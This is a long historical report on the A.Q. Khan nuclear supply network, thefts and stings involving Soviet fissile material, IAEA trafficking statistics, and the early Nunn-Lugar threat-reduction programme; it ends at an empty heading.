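| Dubai | B. S. A. Tahir | Organised shipments and payments | Detained by Malaysia in 2004, with no public charges |
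| Dubai | Peter Griffin, British | Planned Libya's workshop and supplied machines for it, according to Tahir; Griffin denied any part in sales beyond Pakistan | Investigations closed without prosecution |
| Malaysia | Urs Tinner, Swiss | Supervised the making of centrifuge parts | Awaiting trial in Switzerland |
| Switzerland | Friedrich Tinner and his son Marco | Found components and machine tools in Europe | Awaiting trial in Switzerland |
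| South Africa | Johan Meyer | Made equipment to feed gas into the centrifuges and remove it | Free, after prosecutors dropped the charges |
| South Africa | Gerhard Wisser, German, and Daniel Geiges, Swiss | Worked with Meyer on the Libyan order | Awaiting trial in South Africa |
| Switzerland | Gotthard Lerch, German | Tried to obtain parts for Libya's workshop | On trial in Germany, where procedural errors had forced a restart |

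Workers at the Malaysian factory, Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), needed to know little about the parts they made. The factory had about 30 permanent staff. Tahir ordered 14 types of aluminium component, supposedly for the oil and gas industry. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION* (2005) values the order at $3.4 million. Export controls did not cover the metal. Urs Tinner, whom Tahir had placed there as a consultant, took back each drawing when the staff finished a part and erased the copies on the factory's computer, telling them he was protecting trade secrets. When he left in October 2003, he took the computer's hard disk.

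Malaysian officials had an interest in presenting the SCOPE factory as innocent, since the prime minister's son was the largest shareholder in its parent group. American officials reportedly doubted their account. But Malaysia's nuclear experts said they could not tell from photographs that the parts belonged to a centrifuge, so the staff could easily have failed to recognise them. The factory made only about 15% of the components meant for Libya.

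Others knew what they were making. Meyer admitted to prosecutors that he knew his equipment was for an enrichment plant. In an interview with the journalist Steve Coll, quoted in *Inside the A.Q. Khan Network* (Perkovich, 2006), Geiges said he could either do the job or go to the authorities, and that if he went to them he expected to lose his job, part of his pension and any chance of other work. His account was self-serving, but Frits Veerman's treatment in the Netherlands suggests that Geiges's fear was not absurd.

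Geiges also told Coll that the small plant he worked on could produce only about 24 kg of material a year, so Libya would need about 200 years to catch up with Israel. Griffin, who had supplied Pakistan for two decades, said the world would be safer if everyone had "a big stick". Perkovich concludes that greed was the main motive, but that the unequal division between nuclear states and the rest gave such men a ready excuse.

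### How intelligence services exposed the network

Western intelligence services had watched Khan since the late 1970s. German intelligence learned about some of his later orders through Ernst Piffl, a businessman whom a German court convicted in 1998 of exporting centrifuge parts to Pakistan. Piffl revealed at the end of his trial that he had been cooperating with German intelligence, but Khan kept placing orders with Piffl's firm until 2001. Albright and Hinderstein report that American intelligence had at least partly penetrated the network by 2000, and Salisbury writes that the Americans and British had informants inside it by 2003. Neither account names the informants. Breivik and Toft mention speculation that the Tinners had made a deal with the CIA.

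The services did not act at once because they disagreed about when to. Corera describes a vigorous debate between American and British officials, some of whom wanted to keep watching until they knew all of Khan's customers, while others wanted to stop him quickly. Acting also risked exposing their sources. The Americans had complained to Pakistan before, but could not or would not show enough evidence to overcome its denials. After the attacks of September 2001, they also needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda.

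After 2000, while the intelligence services delayed acting, Libya received most of its uranium hexafluoride, the weapon documents and the first large deliveries of P-2 parts. It is unclear how much of this the services saw at the time. Acting earlier might have prevented some of these deliveries, but it might also have left other parts of the network in place.

In October 2003, American, British, German and Italian authorities finally acted, having the German-owned ship BBC China diverted to the Italian port of Taranto while it was carrying goods from Dubai to Libya. Officials there removed five containers on 4 October. The contents listed by Malaysian police add up to about 25,400 aluminium parts of nine types. In November, officers from the CIA and MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, asked Malaysia's police for help investigating Tahir and SCOPE.

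The search missed another container of P-2 components on the same ship. These components reached Libya, and the Libyans themselves reported them to the IAEA and the United States. Tahir also told police that he had sent electrical equipment to Libya through Dubai two weeks after the seizure, and that nobody stopped it. Even with informants inside the network, the services evidently did not know about all of its deliveries.

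On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it was giving up its nuclear weapons programme. The seizure was probably part of the reason, because it showed Gaddafi how much the Americans and British knew. But they were already negotiating with him, and Corera says he had his own reasons for admitting to the programme.

Iran was exposing Khan at about the same time. IAEA inspectors had found traces of highly enriched uranium on its equipment, and to prove that it had not produced the uranium itself, Iran had to admit that it had bought the equipment abroad. According to the Arms Control Association, Khan had written to his Iranian customers urging them to destroy some facilities and tell inspectors that their Pakistani contacts were dead.

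Early in 2004 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, called Musharraf and warned him that the United States would soon make the story public. Pakistan detained Khan soon afterwards. On 4 February Khan confessed on television and said he had acted without official authorisation. Musharraf pardoned him the next day but kept him under house arrest. The IAEA could question him only in writing, through the Pakistani authorities. Khan died in 2021.

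### What Pakistan's government knew

Few outside experts believe that Khan acted entirely alone, because the army guarded the nuclear programme closely. Musharraf said that knowledge is impossible to detect when it changes hands, but Khan shipped complete centrifuges as well as information. Pakistan's export rules also exempted agencies under the defence ministry. At an arms exhibition in Karachi in November 2000, staff at the stand of Khan's laboratory handed out brochures for nuclear products and said the government had approved everything on offer for export. Pakistani intelligence called the brochures fake, although the government itself had advertised nuclear equipment for export.

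The strongest evidence about Iran concerns General Mirza Aslam Beg, Pakistan's army chief from 1988 to 1991. Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official, said Beg told him in 1990 that Pakistan would share nuclear technology with Iran if it did not get enough American support. Robert Oakley, a former US ambassador to Pakistan, said Beg told him in 1991 of an understanding to help Iran's nuclear programme in return for oil and conventional weapons. Beg denied threatening to share the technology. But he later said Khan had told him about a transfer of used centrifuges and assured him they were outdated, which would mean the army chief knew of at least one shipment.

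The civilian government may have known less. Benazir Bhutto, prime minister from 1988 to 1990, said that officers and scientists came to her several times with proposals to export nuclear technology, and that she adopted a policy against it. Beg kept her out of Khan's laboratory, saying that briefings there were for people who needed to know. She and Beg each had an obvious interest in blaming the other. Khan was no more reliable. He claimed at one point that two people close to Bhutto had pressed him to sell to Iran, and at another that army officers had approved it.

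There is also evidence that the state tried to restrain Khan. Pakistan began investigating allegations of transfers in 2000, and its intelligence service raided a plane he had chartered to North Korea but found nothing. Musharraf removed him from the laboratory in March 2001 and later said this was to stop Khan passing on more secrets. Khan also became conspicuously rich, with several estates in Pakistan and a hotel in Mali, which suggests that at least part of the money went to him and not to the government. However, the state may have tolerated his profits because it found the sales useful.

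Whether Pakistani officials knew about the sales probably depends on the customer. Albright and Hinderstein think Pakistan's government is most likely to have known about or approved the North Korean deal, which ran alongside an official missile purchase. Someone in the army very probably knew about the sales to Iran. The case for official knowledge of the Libyan sales is weaker, because the network made most of the later equipment outside Pakistan, and much of it after Khan had lost his post. But the assembled centrifuges came from Pakistan, and it is hard to see how they left without help from officials.

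The United States had reasons not to press Pakistan on the matter. In March 2003 the State Department told Congress that the facts about possible transfers to North Korea did not warrant sanctions. A finding that Pakistan's government was responsible could have obliged the president to cut off aid, or at least to waive the penalty openly. He was planning a $3 billion aid package for the country at the time. When asked about Khan's pardon, the department's spokesman said he did not think it was for the United States "to sit in judgment".

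### What the buyers did with their purchases

Libya never ran an enrichment plant. It first successfully tested a single P-1 centrifuge in October 2000, then began installing three cascades, or groups of connected centrifuges, the largest of which was to have 64 machines. In April 2002 it moved the equipment for security reasons before finishing any of the cascades. The later P-2 deliveries contained no rotating parts, so Libya could not assemble any machines from them. It had not enriched any uranium when it gave up the programme.

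The network seems only partly to blame for Libya's failure. It did not deliver the hardest parts, and Meyer's company in South Africa tried and failed to make the rotors, but Libya had done just as badly with other suppliers. A foreign expert worked on centrifuges there from the early 1980s until 1992 without producing a working one. In 1986 Libya bought a uranium conversion plant from a Japanese company, assembled part of it and never operated it. Salisbury notes that much of Khan's equipment barely left its packing crates, and that illicit suppliers have difficulty passing on expertise along with machines. The Libyan official who turned Khan down in 1984 seems to have judged his country's abilities correctly.

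Albright and Hinderstein were more worried. In 2005 they thought Libya could have assembled the plant within four or five years if nobody had exposed the network, because the sellers had promised continuing technical help. No one can test this estimate now, and it assumes the network would have solved its rotor problem and Libya would have found enough competent staff.

Iran achieved far more, although it started with much less. It had drawings, a few samples and later some second-rate machines, and it took about twelve years from the first purchase to test P-1 centrifuges successfully. By then its workshops, many belonging to the defence industry, could make most of the parts. In November 2007 the IAEA counted 2,952 centrifuges at Natanz, in 18 cascades of 164. Salisbury writes that by 2023 Iran had developed at least ten centrifuge models and enriched thousands of kilograms of uranium.

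Khan's contribution to that success is hard to separate from Iran's own work. Albright and Hinderstein think it unlikely that Iran could have learned to enrich uranium with centrifuges without him. Salisbury cites research that casts doubt on whether a determined state needs such a supplier. Inspectors who saw Iran's machines in 2003 recognised the Dutch design but noticed modifications. This is consistent with a programme that saved years of research by starting from Khan's drawings and then did its own engineering.

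North Korea also moved beyond what Khan probably gave it. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, visited a modern-looking plant there in 2010 that appeared to have about 2,000 working centrifuges. If Khan supplied only two dozen, North Korea must have made or bought the rest.

### Light sentences and new rules

Few members of the network had received serious punishment by early 2007. Breivik and Toft counted about fifteen people charged in eight countries, with sentences ranging from fines to just over seven years in prison. Rainer Vollmerich, a German who had bought goods for Pakistan itself, received the longest sentence. Slebos received four months and a fine in 2005, and appealed. Pakistani authorities questioned up to 25 employees of the laboratory and prosecuted none.

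Members of the network were hard to convict, partly because many of the components were ordinary industrial goods, so prosecutors had to prove that the seller knew their real purpose. The evidence was also spread across several countries that did not share it. Germany asked four other countries for help with the case against Lerch and received no answer. Switzerland asked the United States for information on the Tinners and did not get it. Governments may have been protecting their intelligence sources, in which case the secrecy that helped expose the network also hindered the prosecutions.

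In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to criminalize helping non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to maintain effective export controls. Until then the main controls had come from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which was voluntary and which Malaysia had never joined. Khan's known customers were governments, so the ban on helping non-state actors would not have covered his sales. The export-control requirement would have mattered more. But South Africa and Turkey already belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and had failed to enforce its rules, which shows that adopting export rules was not enough without enforcement.

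In May 2004 the group agreed that its members should adopt catch-all rules like the Dutch one. Such rules work only if officials have some reason to suspect an order, so a factory such as SCOPE's could still have escaped them.

The Proliferation Security Initiative targets goods already in transit. President George W. Bush announced it in May 2003 as an agreement among 11 countries to stop and search vessels suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction or related technology. The Council on Foreign Relations and Albright and Hinderstein both credit it with the BBC China seizure four months later. It has no organisation or budget of its own, and it depends on knowing which ship to stop. That knowledge can easily fall short, as it did when searchers missed a container at Taranto.

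Albright and Hinderstein warned in 2006 that the risk of another network remained high. In 2023, Salisbury found that no network quite like Khan's had appeared in two decades, although he thought one still could. Over that period, Iran and North Korea had bought what they needed directly from foreign companies, much as Khan had done for Pakistan. Salisbury's main candidate for a successor is North Korea, which has tested nuclear weapons, needs money and helped Syria build a reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. He argues that North Korea's leadership would probably approve any sale, so tighter supervision of scientists would do little to prevent it.

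Khan's designs may also still be circulating. The IAEA reported in 2008 that much of the network's sensitive information, including material on weapon design, was stored electronically. Gulf News' *Report on Libya details robust nuclear trade* states that officials had found blueprints for at least two types of nuclear weapon on computers belonging to Swiss businessmen associated with Khan. Even if investigators seized those computers, they could not confirm that nobody had copied the files.

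## Thefts of fissile material after the Soviet collapse

Khan's customers still had to enrich their own uranium, and Libya never managed it. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its existing bomb material offered a possible shortcut. NTI's *The Nunn-Lugar Vision* puts the Soviet stock at 30,000 warheads, with enough material for 60,000 more. Over the next few years, workers, servicemen and middlemen got hold of small amounts of this material, and police caught some of them trying to sell it.

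### Why Soviet security failed

Soviet nuclear security depended mainly on controlling people. Major plants stood in closed cities, which outsiders could not freely enter, and employees had good jobs to lose. Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch institute in Podolsk, south of Moscow, described this to the American documentary series Frontline in 1996. In the transcript, *Yuri Smirnov* (the title gets his first name wrong), he says nobody thought of stealing uranium because "it was not a candy factory". He recalls that whole families worked at the institute, that it paid well, and that staff did not tell their neighbours where they worked.

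There was much less to stop an employee who decided to steal. An American official told the Center for Public Integrity (2015), an investigative newsroom, that some sites had no seals, no badge systems and no computerised record of how much material they held.

The economic collapse then removed much of the existing protection. Guards went for months without pay and some left their posts, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Why We Still Need to Cooperate with Russia on Nuclear Security* (2016). Some sites could not pay for electricity, so their alarms and cameras stopped working. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* records that experts were still warning the US Congress in 1996 about crumbling security and a lack of accounting procedures. The poor accounting may have been the most lasting problem, because even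 a site that rehired its guards could not work out what it had lost without knowing how much it had originally held.

### Thefts by insiders

Smirnov was the first known thief of bomb-grade material in Russia. He had worked at Luch for more than 25 years, and his duties included weighing and accounting for the highly enriched uranium that research teams used, according to CSIS's *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*. In 1992, prices rose much faster than his salary. He read a newspaper article about people who had stolen 1,200 g of uranium and decided to do the same.

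From May to September he took 50 to 70 g at a time, usually while his colleagues were out smoking, and kept it in a jar on his balcony. The institute allowed for some loss of uranium during processing, so small thefts did not show up in its accounts. It had no radiation detectors at the exits, and nobody searched his bag. He stopped at about 1.5 kg, partly because he had passed the figure in the newspaper and partly because he was losing his nerve.

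Smirnov had no buyer. He planned to walk around Moscow dropping hints at company offices, and hoped to make $500, about two years' pay, for a new refrigerator and stove. In October police arrested him at Podolsk station. By his account, he happened to be greeting neighbours whom the police suspected of stealing batteries. Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* says the police suspected Smirnov himself of stealing equipment from Luch. In both accounts, the police were not looking for uranium. A court gave him three years' probation.

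Most of the early cases resembled this one. Potter and Sokova (2002), in *Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS*, reviewed the significant cases from the former Soviet states and found that the typical thief of 1992 to 1995 was an employee who acted alone, needed money and had little idea how to find a buyer.

Naval stores near Murmansk, in the far north, were also vulnerable. In July 1993 two servicemen stole fuel rods from the base at Andreeva Guba. Security forces discovered the theft and arrested the men the same day. In November thieves took more fuel from the Sevmorput shipyard. That case came to light the following June, after a suspect's brother asked a co-worker to help find a buyer and the co-worker told the authorities.

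Bellona (2002), a Norwegian environmental group, describes a theft in the Murmansk region in which the thief cut a padlock to reach an unguarded store. It dates the theft to 1992 and gives the amount as 15 kg, but this is probably a garbled account of the Sevmorput case.

The Center for Public Integrity reports that in 1994 a metalworker carried 1.7 kg of enriched uranium out of the Elektrostal fuel plant near Moscow in a bag of apples. Agents of the Federal Security Service (FSB), the main successor to the KGB, learned that he was looking for a buyer and caught him in a sting in June 1995.

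The table lists the seizures of more than 100 g that Potter and Sokova found for 1992 to 2001. The fourth column gives each amount of uranium multiplied by its enrichment.

| Recovered | Place | Material | U-235 or plutonium in it | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1992 | Podolsk | 1.5 kg of uranium at 90% | 1.35 kg | Chance arrest |
| May 1993 | Vilnius, Lithuania | about 150 g of uranium at 50% | 0.08 kg | Discovery in a bank vault, inside a shipment of beryllium |
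| July 1993 | Andreeva Guba | 1.8 kg of uranium at 36% | 0.65 kg | Security forces found fuel missing |
| March 1994 | St Petersburg (disputed) | 3.05 kg of uranium at 90% | 2.75 kg | Arrest of three sellers |
| June 1994 | Sevmorput | 4.5 kg of uranium at 20% | 0.90 kg | Report by a co-worker |
| August 1994 | Munich | 560 g of mixed plutonium and uranium | 0.36 kg of plutonium | Police sting |
| December 1994 | Prague | 2.7 kg of uranium at 87.7% | 2.37 kg | Anonymous tip about a parked car |
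| June 1995 | Moscow | 1.7 kg of uranium at 21% | 0.36 kg | Police sting |
| April 2000 | Batumi, Georgia | 920 g of uranium at 30% | 0.28 kg | Arrest of four suspects |
| May 2000 | Elektrostal | 3.7 kg of uranium at 21% | 0.78 kg | Arrest during an attempted sale |

The uranium in these cases contained about 9.5 kg of U-235 in total, well under half the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg. The Sevmorput theft was the largest by weight, but the uranium stolen there contained less U-235 than Smirnov's jar.

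### Munich and the police as buyers

On 10 August 1994 police at Munich airport arrested a Colombian, Justiniano Torres, and two Spaniards after a Lufthansa flight from Moscow. Their luggage held reactor fuel containing 363 g of plutonium. The police were waiting because German undercover agents had arranged to buy the fuel. Frontline's *Munich* reports that the same undercover buyer had been involved two months earlier in Landshut, where police seized less than a gram of highly enriched uranium.

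In the spring of 1995 the magazine *Der Spiegel* accused the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, of staging the affair. *The Independent* reported that the magazine had evidence that agents had lured the sellers to market. The BND's chiefs rejected the charge. The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, opened an inquiry, and its report, *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des 1. Untersuchungsausschusses nach Artikel 44 des Grundgesetzes* (1998), gives a detailed chronology.

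Talk of a nuclear deal began among business contacts in Spain in autumn 1993. Two people in those circles were, or soon became, informants for the German authorities. On 31 May 1994 one informant attended a meeting of the dealers at a Madrid hotel for the federal police. In July Torres and one of the Spaniards took the train from Moscow to Berlin, and on 25 July the sellers handed a sample of plutonium to undercover agents in a Munich hotel room. Torres then travelled back to Moscow. The agents had been posing as buyers for more than two weeks when the 363 g arrived.

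The authorities did have a reason to pursue the sellers. Informants had told them in July that up to 1 kg of plutonium was already in Germany, and a sting might have drawn it out. Torres may also have found his supplier before he met the Munich buyers. RFE/RL, summarising German press reports of a letter from Moscow, said he paid $2,000 for two grams of material in June and obtained about 400 g in early August. But even the June purchase came after the informant's meeting in Madrid, so it does not prove that Torres acted without encouragement.

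In July 1995 a Munich court sentenced the three men to three to five years in prison. The judge had suggested that the sentences might be lighter if the BND had triggered the deal. Prosecutors did not charge the undercover agents over their part in it, according to FECL's *Three Men Sentenced in Munich Plutonium Trial* (1995). But in 1996 a Munich court issued penalty orders against one of the informants and a BND employee for false testimony in connection with the trial. By 1999 prosecutors in Augsburg had dropped all their own investigations into the import, according to Jungle World's *Illegale Kreisläufe* (1999).

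The Los Angeles Times' *German Spy Chief Under Fire Over Alleged Plutonium Sting* (1995) pointed out that such an operation would have encouraged the smuggling Germany was trying to prevent. That risk exists whether or not the BND started this deal. A sting takes material off the market if the seller already has it, but if he does not, the offer of money gives him a reason to find some and may lead somebody inside a plant to steal it. News of a rich buyer could also tempt people who had never heard from the police, just as Smirnov got his idea from a newspaper.

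Stings also distort the evidence about demand. Potter and Sokova found that the buyers were undercover police or intelligence agents in most of the early cases. These cases show that people were willing to sell bomb material, but little about whether anyone else wanted to buy it.

Russian officials denied that the Munich plutonium was theirs, and one claimed that the Germans must have flown it to Moscow so they could fly it out again. German scientists measured its exact composition but had nothing to compare it with, because neither Russia nor the United States would supply data for an international database. The best clue to its origin came from the FSB, which gave the Germans a list of possible Russian contacts to question Torres about. The list included Eduard Baranov, who had recruited the man who smuggled the Prague uranium. If the list was right, two of the most serious seizures of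 1994 may have shared a supplier.

### Later seizures in Georgia and Moldova

Later seizures were smaller. The Center for Public Integrity published a list by Lyudmila Zaitseva of the University of Salzburg that includes three in Georgia: about 170 g at the border village of Sadakhlo in 2003, 79.5 g in Tbilisi in 2006, and 18 g in Tbilisi in 2010. All three were uranium enriched to 89%, so they may have come from the same place, but the enrichment alone does not prove it.

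Better evidence links three even smaller seizures to a common source. In May 1999 a Bulgarian border guard searched a car at the Danube crossing at Ruse and found a receipt for "uranium 235", then a lead container hidden in an air compressor in the boot. Paris police found a similar container in a van in July 2001. In June 2011 police in Chisinau, Moldova, arrested a lawyer, Teodor Chetrus, who had brought a third container to a supposed buyer. The buyer was working with the police and had deposited more than $330,000 in a bank as an initial payment.

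Each container held a few grams of highly enriched uranium. American and French scientists concluded that all of it came from the same stockpile, and officials traced it to Mayak, a plant in a closed city in the Urals. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory dated the Bulgarian sample to within a month of 30 October 1993. Scientists at a Russian institute agreed with Livermore's measurements but said that any nuclear state with suitable plants could have produced the uranium.

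In all three cases the sellers said they could supply more. Five current or former American officials told the Center for Public Integrity that the US intelligence community believed thieves in the 1990s had taken enough fissile material for a bomb and had been looking for a buyer ever since.

This may be right, but the samples do not prove it. The sellers had reason to exaggerate, and the reported amounts varied widely. The Paris seller offered 30 kg. In Moldova, an investigator spoke of 10 kg, while the country's supreme court put the planned sale at 1 kg. Livermore scientists wrote that the Bulgarian glass ampoule resembled those in which Russian plants keep samples from each production run, and Matthew Bunn said it was easy to imagine someone sweeping hundreds of such samples into a suitcase. A theft like that would explain the matching containers even if there were no larger store of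 uranium, since 100 samples of 10 g would total only 1 kg.

Moldovan police might have learned more from the alleged organiser, a former Russian officer, but they heard that he had fled to Russia. They asked the Russian authorities about him several times but received no answer.

### Doubtful cases and Lebed's missing bombs

The St Petersburg case appears on most lists because Russia reported it to the IAEA. Potter and Sokova found no independent confirmation and no reports of a prosecution. Some Russian analysts suspected that officials had invented or altered the case to have something to report. But press accounts were detailed. The Center for Public Integrity describes an Elektrostal machinist who smuggled the uranium out in protective gloves and gave it to a butcher relative, who kept it in his refrigerator. The Moscow Times' *Petersburg Arrests 3 for Trying to Sell Uranium* reported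 that an Elektrostal employee had stolen 2 kg and sent his son to sell it. The two accounts differ on the amount and the courier, but both suggest that something happened.

The largest case on Potter and Sokova's list may never have happened. In December 1998 the regional head of the FSB in Chelyabinsk, the province that contains Mayak, announced that his officers had stopped workers at a nuclear site from stealing 18.5 kg of material. An official at Russia's atomic energy ministry later confirmed that it was highly enriched uranium, and another said it would have been enough for a bomb. No reports of a trial followed. Some Russian researchers thought the local FSB had made the story up to impress Moscow, since the announcement came two days before the secret services' annual holiday. Even if the story is true, the workers never removed the uranium, although a 2002 US intelligence report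 listed the case as a theft.

In 1997 Alexander Lebed, a retired general who had briefly been secretary of Russia's Security Council, said that Russia could not account for scores of nuclear bombs small enough to fit in a suitcase. The government denied it. Most analysts doubt the claim because Lebed's numbers kept changing and no such bomb has turned up. Small warheads also need regular maintenance, so any that disappeared in the early 1990s would probably have stopped working properly years ago. Lebed may have been sincere, since incomplete records could have made bombs look missing when they were in another depot or had already been dismantled.

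Nobody has confirmed the theft of a complete nuclear weapon. Every case listed by Potter and Sokova and by Zaitseva involved only material. The lack of confirmed thefts is more reassuring for warheads than it would be for uranium, because guards can count warheads, whereas a worker can remove uranium powder a few grams at a time. Rose Gottemoeller, an American arms control expert, still told The Foreign Service Journal (2007) that she "can't prove a negative" and so could not guarantee that every warhead was safe.

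### What the IAEA database counts

The IAEA set up its Incident and Trafficking Database in 1995. Governments report to it voluntarily, and 145 now take part. It began as a record of illicit trafficking, but the agency later widened it to cover any nuclear or other radioactive material outside regulatory control. According to the IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)*, this includes losses, failed attempts, improper disposal and scams in which the material on sale is harmless.

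The headline total is therefore a poor measure of nuclear theft. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) gives 4,626 incidents from 1993 to the end of 2025. Only 14% involved nuclear material of any kind, and most of what people stole or lost was equipment such as medical and industrial radiation sources. The agency sorts the incidents into three groups:

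| Connection with trafficking or malicious use | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or likely | 359 | 8% |
| Undetermined | 1,120 | 24% |
| Unlikely or absent | 3,147 | 68% |

The total includes 730 thefts or attempted thefts of radioactive material, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). About 400 took place during authorised transport, and the material is still missing in roughly 240 of those cases.

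Year-to-year changes can also mislead. Governments reported 236 incidents in 2025, up from 147 in 2024, but the agency attributes the rise to late reports of older cases.

Few incidents involve material that could fuel a bomb. The IAEA counted 18 confirmed trafficking incidents with highly enriched uranium or plutonium in its fact sheet for 1993 to 2004. A year later it counted 16 for a longer period, and Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019* gives 14 for the years since 1993. Because each count covers a longer period than the last, the total can fall only if old cases are removed or reclassified.

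The IAEA dates the last seizure of kilograms of such material to 1994. But Zaitseva's list includes 1.7 kg that Russian agents seized in Moscow in June 1995, and marks the case as confirmed by the IAEA. The agency may be dating the case by the theft, which was in May 1994.

When Potter and Sokova compared their cases with the database in 2002, it also left out some of the best-documented thefts (Luch, Andreeva Guba and Sevmorput) but included the disputed St Petersburg seizure. The database starts in 1993, which explains the absence of Luch but not of the two naval thefts. For 1993 to 2001, the agency recorded 8.73 kg of stolen and recovered material, while a Stanford University database recorded more than 40 kg. Much of that gap is probably due to which doubtful cases each included. The 18.5 kg from Chelyabinsk would account for more than half of it.

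Press reports, by contrast, often exaggerate. Potter and Sokova mention front-page stories in 2001 about "weapons grade" uranium in Georgia and Turkey that turned out to be low-enriched, and the corrections received little attention.

### Thefts that nobody detected

Of the ten seizures in the first table, apparently only the one at Andreeva Guba began with someone noticing that material was missing. The others came from tips, searches, chance and attempts to sell. The known cases therefore mostly involve thieves who had to look for a buyer, since looking for one exposed them. Someone who stole to order and delivered directly would have been much less likely to appear on any list.

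Potter and Sokova could confirm no new significant trafficking cases from mid-1995 to 1998, and they describe a long argument over why. Optimists credited better security, while pessimists thought the amateurs of the early 1990s might have given way to organised groups that did not get caught. Potter and Sokova thought the cases after 1998 gave the pessimists some support, since more of the material seemed to be moving south towards the Middle East, but they found no clear evidence of a developed black market.

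A few years without seizures would prove little, because stolen material can stay hidden for a long time. The uranium that Moldovan police seized in 2011 was probably about 18 years old. If the American officials are right that the same group had been offering it since the 1990s, the group had failed to sell its stock for more than a decade, which suggests that buyers were scarce. The IAEA also found that most trafficking in highly enriched uranium and plutonium involved sellers with no buyer lined up, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports latest trafficking statistics*. Officials did mention a potential buyer from Sudan who was in Chisinau at the time of the 2011 deal.

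At least one loss never led to a confirmed seizure. A physics institute at Sukhumi, in the breakaway Georgian region of Abkhazia, listed about 2 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment in its 1992 inventory. Fighting then closed the site, and when Russian inspectors entered five years later, they found it abandoned and the uranium gone. In 2001 an official of the institute said the loss was only 655 g and the uranium had turned up in Poland. A year later he said 655 g was just his laboratory's share. Neither Georgia nor Poland has acknowledged recovering it.

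American intelligence agencies believe there were other such losses. In 2005 they judged it "highly unlikely" that Russia had recovered everything reported stolen, and the CIA repeated this judgement in 2011. Porter Goss, then the CIA's director, told senators in 2005 that enough material was unaccounted for to build a weapon. But material that is unaccounted for was not necessarily stolen. In 2001 a Russian regulator reported a serious discrepancy between what one site had recorded sending and what another had received, which could have been caused by theft or a clerical error.

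Russian officials have given inconsistent accounts. One said in 1999 that there had been 52 thefts of nuclear material, and another said a year later that there had been at least 23 attempts in ten years. In 2015 a senior official of Rosatom, the state nuclear company, said that no nuclear material anywhere in the world was out of control. Opening the plants' records might not settle the matter. Smirnov said that Luch could not add the uranium it got back to its totals, presumably because they had balanced without it, and so did not know what to do with it.

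## The Nunn-Lugar programme and what it achieved

Congress voted to help secure the Soviet arsenal in November 1991, about six months before Leonid Smirnov first took uranium from the Luch institute. Senators Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, and Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican, came up with the idea. That August, hardliners had detained the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in an attempted coup. After it failed, Nunn flew to Moscow and asked Gorbachev whether he had kept control of the nuclear weapons throughout. According to NTI, which Nunn later co-founded, Gorbachev did not answer.

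After their first attempt to use defence money for this purpose met fierce opposition, the senators invited colleagues to hear from visiting Russians and from experts who had studied the danger. The Senate then passed their amendment by 86 votes to 8, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on 12 December, two weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved. The amendment let the Defense Department take $400 million from its other accounts to help destroy Soviet weapons, store and move them safely, and keep them from spreading.

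Some members of Congress called the programme foreign aid and wanted to spend the money on American forces. Others warned that it would let the Soviets spend more of their own money on new weapons. Senator Joe Biden replied that the United States would be "assisting ourselves". The Congressional Research Service notes that members repeated these arguments for the next twenty years.

The programme spent little at first. American officials had to negotiate an umbrella agreement with each country, covering matters such as customs and legal immunity for American staff, and Russian military secrecy slowed the projects. Spending rose under President Clinton. In the mid-1990s the Energy and State departments took over the projects that relied on their expertise and funded them from their own budgets. Jasinski, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, writes that the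 Bush administration proposed cuts in early 2001. Congress restored most of the money and added $200 million after the attacks of 11 September, which brought the total for fiscal year 2002 to over $1 billion.

By 2012 Congress had provided more than $13 billion. That year's budget was about $508 million for Defense, $450 million for Energy and $75 million for State. These totals include work on chemical and biological weapons, so they don't show how much was spent on nuclear security. Biological projects took just over half of the Defense Department's share in 2012.

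### Moving warheads and cutting up missiles

The Soviet collapse left nuclear weapons in four countries. Kazakhstan alone had more than a thousand warheads, according to Kassenova's *Project Sapphire* (2022), but it could not launch them because it lacked the command system. In 1992 Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Belarus promised to send all their warheads to Russia. The United States paid for armoured blankets and containers for transporting the warheads, safer railway wagons, and vehicles for responding to accidents. The last warheads reached Russia by the end of 1996.

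Three countries that might have kept nuclear weapons gave them up, but American money was only part of the reason. The Clinton administration and some outside analysts thought the aid had given them an incentive. In November 1992 Lugar told Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, that $100 to $200 million would be available to destroy missiles and silos, according to a cable published by the National Security Archive (2014). The Defense Department eventually provided about $109 million there for destroying missiles and related facilities. Ukraine, which took much more persuading, received about $629 million. Kassenova argues that Kazakhstan had decided for itself not to become a nuclear state, so it might have sent the warheads back for less.

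More than half of the Defense Department's money went to destroying weapons and the systems that carry them. American equipment and specialists helped cut up missiles, fill in silos and scrap submarines, mostly to meet the limits in the START arms treaty. This reduced the number of weapons Russia could fire at the United States. It did less to prevent leakage, because large delivery systems such as submarines were unlikely to be stolen. It also created a new problem, since warheads taken off missiles had to be stored, and dismantling them left fissile material that was easier to carry than a warhead.

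For that material, the United States supplied more than 26,000 containers and spent about $400 million on a storage building at Mayak, the plant in the Urals to which officials later traced the uranium seized in Moldova. The building was ready in December 2003 but received no material until July 2006. By 2012 the two governments had still not agreed on how the Americans would confirm that the material inside came from dismantled warheads.

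One project was a waste. The United States spent nearly $100 million on a plant to dispose of liquid missile fuel. Russia used much of the fuel in space rockets while the plant was being built, and in 2002 it told the Americans that none was left.

### Locks, fences and inventories

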